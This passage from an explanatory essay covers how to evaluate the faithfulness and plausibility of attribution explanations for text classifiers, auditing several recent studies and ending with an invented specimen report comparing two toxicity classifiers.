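This happened with the version of UNIREX that learned from human rationales without the faithfulness terms. Among the methods that used human rationales, it scored highest on plausibility and task performance and lowest on faithfulness, yet its composite score was higher than every baseline's. Chan and colleagues also published the three parts separately, so readers can see the weakness. When they compared only some methods, they reported raw scores instead of NRG. But they used the composite score to select training settings, so its equal weights also influenced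 which models they tested.

Researchers can at least show how much the weights matter by varying them. In *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) varied the relative weights of privacy and explanation quality for classifiers trained on texts that software had rewritten to protect the writers' privacy. There was usually a trade-off between the two goals, but they were compatible in some configurations. The researchers compared results only within each rewriting method, because the methods define their levels of privacy differently. Faithfulness scores need the same caution when their scale differs between models.

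### Surveys, a checklist and a toolkit

Researchers have no standard way to report explanation quality, even on its own. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human judges and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. They found no agreed protocol and no consensus on which metrics to use. They also cite evidence that many studies still rely on a few hand-picked examples, which makes it easy to select flattering ones.

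Examples are also ambiguous, since a strange-looking heat map may accurately describe a flawed model or misrepresent a good one. Accuracy and faithfulness scores help distinguish these cases, but neither can show which one applies to a single prediction.

*Explainability in Practice* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for text, warns against relying on a single faithfulness metric. It compares several recent benchmarks and finds that attention weights are the least reliable attributions when people read them directly as explanations.

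In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies. Its items fall into three groups:

- **The question:** the model and the output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the baseline.
- **The method:** what it means for a feature to be absent, how the method samples inputs or steps along a path, its mathematical guarantees, and its approximation error and random seeds.
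- **The evidence:** a sanity check, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and known weaknesses that apply.

A typical sanity check replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. If the attributions barely change, they can't be describing what the model learned.

The checklist doesn't include the model's accuracy. One of its two worked examples covers a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The example includes an infidelity of 0.012 and a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, but not how often the model is right. Omitting accuracy is reasonable for a checklist about attributions, but a study that draws conclusions about both measures needs to report more. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

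*EvalxNLP* (2025) presents a software toolkit with a similar gap. The toolkit runs eight attribution methods on text models and measures the faithfulness, plausibility and complexity of the explanations, but not the models' accuracy. It uses the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which weaken words in proportion to their scores instead of removing them completely, which the paper describes as less accurate.

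The toolkit also computes the area under the threshold-performance curve, which tracks the model's performance as more of its top-scored tokens are masked. A lower area indicates more faithful attributions. The area can mislead users who compare models, because each curve starts at the model's performance on full texts. Suppose masking never changes the accuracy of two classifiers, one at 0.90 and the other at 0.50. Their areas are 0.90 and 0.50, so the less accurate classifier appears to have more faithful attributions, although neither classifier's attributions identify tokens that affect its accuracy.

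### Auditing a joint study

A study from July 2026 shows how missing baselines can affect conclusions about both measures. Firmawan and Darnoto, in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, fine-tuned four transformers on IMDB film reviews and on Twitter posts that may contain hate speech. They masked the 1, 3 or 5 tokens with the highest SHAP scores or attention weights, and measured the average absolute change in the model's confidence. These are the results for SHAP with five masked tokens:

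| Model | Accuracy, IMDB | Change in confidence, IMDB | Accuracy, hate speech | Change in confidence, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 95.6% | 49.3 | 91.3% | 39.8 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2% | 47.1 | 89.7% | 37.4 |
| BERT | 92.8% | 42.7 | 87.4% | 33.8 |
| DistilBERT | 91.3% | 38.5 | 85.1% | 30.2 |

In hate-speech detection, all four models are less accurate than a classifier that always answers "not hate speech". Only 5.8% of the posts are hate speech, so that classifier would be 94.2% accurate. On the 4,957 test posts, it would make about 288 mistakes, compared with about 431 for DeBERTa. The paper doesn't report this baseline.

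Macro-F1 should have revealed the problem, but the published F1 scores don't fit the described data. With 5.8% hate speech and an accuracy of 91.3%, macro-F1 can't exceed about 76%. It reaches that maximum only if the model finds every hateful post and all its errors are false alarms, which gives an F1 of 57% for hate speech and 95% for the other class. The paper reports 89.8% for DeBERTa. If the scores were instead averages weighted by class size, F1 could be that high, but recall would then equal the accuracy of 91.3%, and the paper reports 89.4%. Either the test set had a different class balance, in which case the 94.2% baseline would also change, or some of the figures are wrong.

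Firmawan and Darnoto compare four models on two datasets, using two attribution methods and three numbers of masked tokens. All 12 resulting sets of deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, rank the models in the same order as accuracy. Firmawan and Darnoto nevertheless conclude that better predictive performance doesn't necessarily correspond to higher faithfulness.

The opposite conclusion would also be premature. The deletion scores are raw, so a model that starts with higher confidence can show a larger drop when words are masked. The 12 rankings aren't independent, because they all come from the same four models. Each model was trained with a single seed and tested on 200 texts per dataset, and the paper gives no error bars. It also gives no scores for masking random tokens, so it is unclear how much of the change in confidence is due to the attributions.

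Three details of the deletion test make the scores even harder to interpret. The study uses absolute changes, so masking a word counts in an attribution's favour even if it makes the model more confident. A random sample of 200 posts would contain only about 12 hateful ones, so the hate-speech scores mostly describe predictions about non-hateful posts. Five tokens are about 2% of an average IMDB review but 24% of an average post, so the faithfulness scores for the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

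The finding that SHAP outperformed attention in all 24 comparisons is better supported. Each comparison uses the same model and texts for both methods, so differences in confidence between models don't matter. But SHAP has an advantage because it calculates its scores by masking tokens, much as the test does.

The study's other conclusion, that more accurate models don't necessarily have more stable explanations, does match its figures. On 50 neutral sentences, DistilBERT had the highest consistency score for SHAP (0.64) and DeBERTa the lowest (0.55). But it is unclear what these scores measure, because the paper defines consistency as the correlation between SHAP and attention rankings, which would give one score per model, and then reports separate scores for SHAP and attention.

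Firmawan and Darnoto don't measure sufficiency or report faithfulness separately for right and wrong predictions. They examined 150 misclassified texts per dataset by hand and noticed that SHAP scores were often less concentrated on a few words. Deletion scores for those texts would have shown whether the attributions were also less faithful.

### A specimen report

The report below compares two invented classifiers, X and Y, that label comments as toxic or not toxic. Its deletion scores are AOPC values averaged over 2,000 random test comments.

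| Item | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10,000 comments, 10% toxic | Readers need the class sizes to interpret accuracy |
| Accuracy | X 95.0%, Y 94.8%; always "not toxic" 90.0% | The baseline shows what a model can score without learning anything |
| Macro-F1 | X 0.86, Y 0.86; always "not toxic" 0.47 | Accuracy can hide failures on the smaller class |
| Seeds | Five per classifier; standard deviation at most 0.3 points for accuracy and 0.03 for normalised scores | Retraining can change attributions even when accuracy stays the same |
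| Attribution method | Integrated gradients for the predicted label's probability; mask-token baseline; 100 steps | Different settings can produce different attributions |
| Word removal | One word at a time, replaced by the mask token; both classifiers saw masked texts in training | The way of removing words affects the score, and unfamiliar gaps can distort it |
| Raw comprehensiveness (higher is better) | X 0.45, Y 0.55 | It shows whether removing the top-scored words matters |
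| Raw sufficiency (lower is better) | X 0.20, Y 0.50 | It shows whether the top-scored words are enough, and can disagree with comprehensiveness |
| Random order of deletion, raw | X 0.32, Y 0.52 | It shows how much damage deletion does without any information from an attribution |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | X 0.70, Y 0.50; random order 0.44 for both | The range of possible raw scores differs between models |
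| Normalised sufficiency | X 0.20, Y 0.40; random order 0.44 for both | The same correction applies to both deletion measures |
| Normalised comprehensiveness, right predictions | X 0.71, Y 0.50; random order 0.44 for both | Right predictions dominate the overall average |
| Normalised comprehensiveness, wrong predictions (about 100 per classifier) | X 0.52, Y 0.49; random order 0.45 for both | Explanations can differ between right and wrong answers, as Patil found for DeepSeek-R1 |

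The same random baseline works for both deletion measures because reversing a random order gives another random order. A report on a single classifier could omit the normalised scores and instead give the raw scores separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

The difference in accuracy here is small enough to be due to the choice of seeds. Y has the higher raw comprehensiveness, but deleting words in random order lowers its confidence almost as much. After normalisation, X's attributions are clearly more faithful on both measures, so X is the better choice for someone who needs explanations. But when X is wrong, its attributions are only slightly more faithful than random ones, so a developer shouldn't rely on them alone to find the causes of its mistakes.
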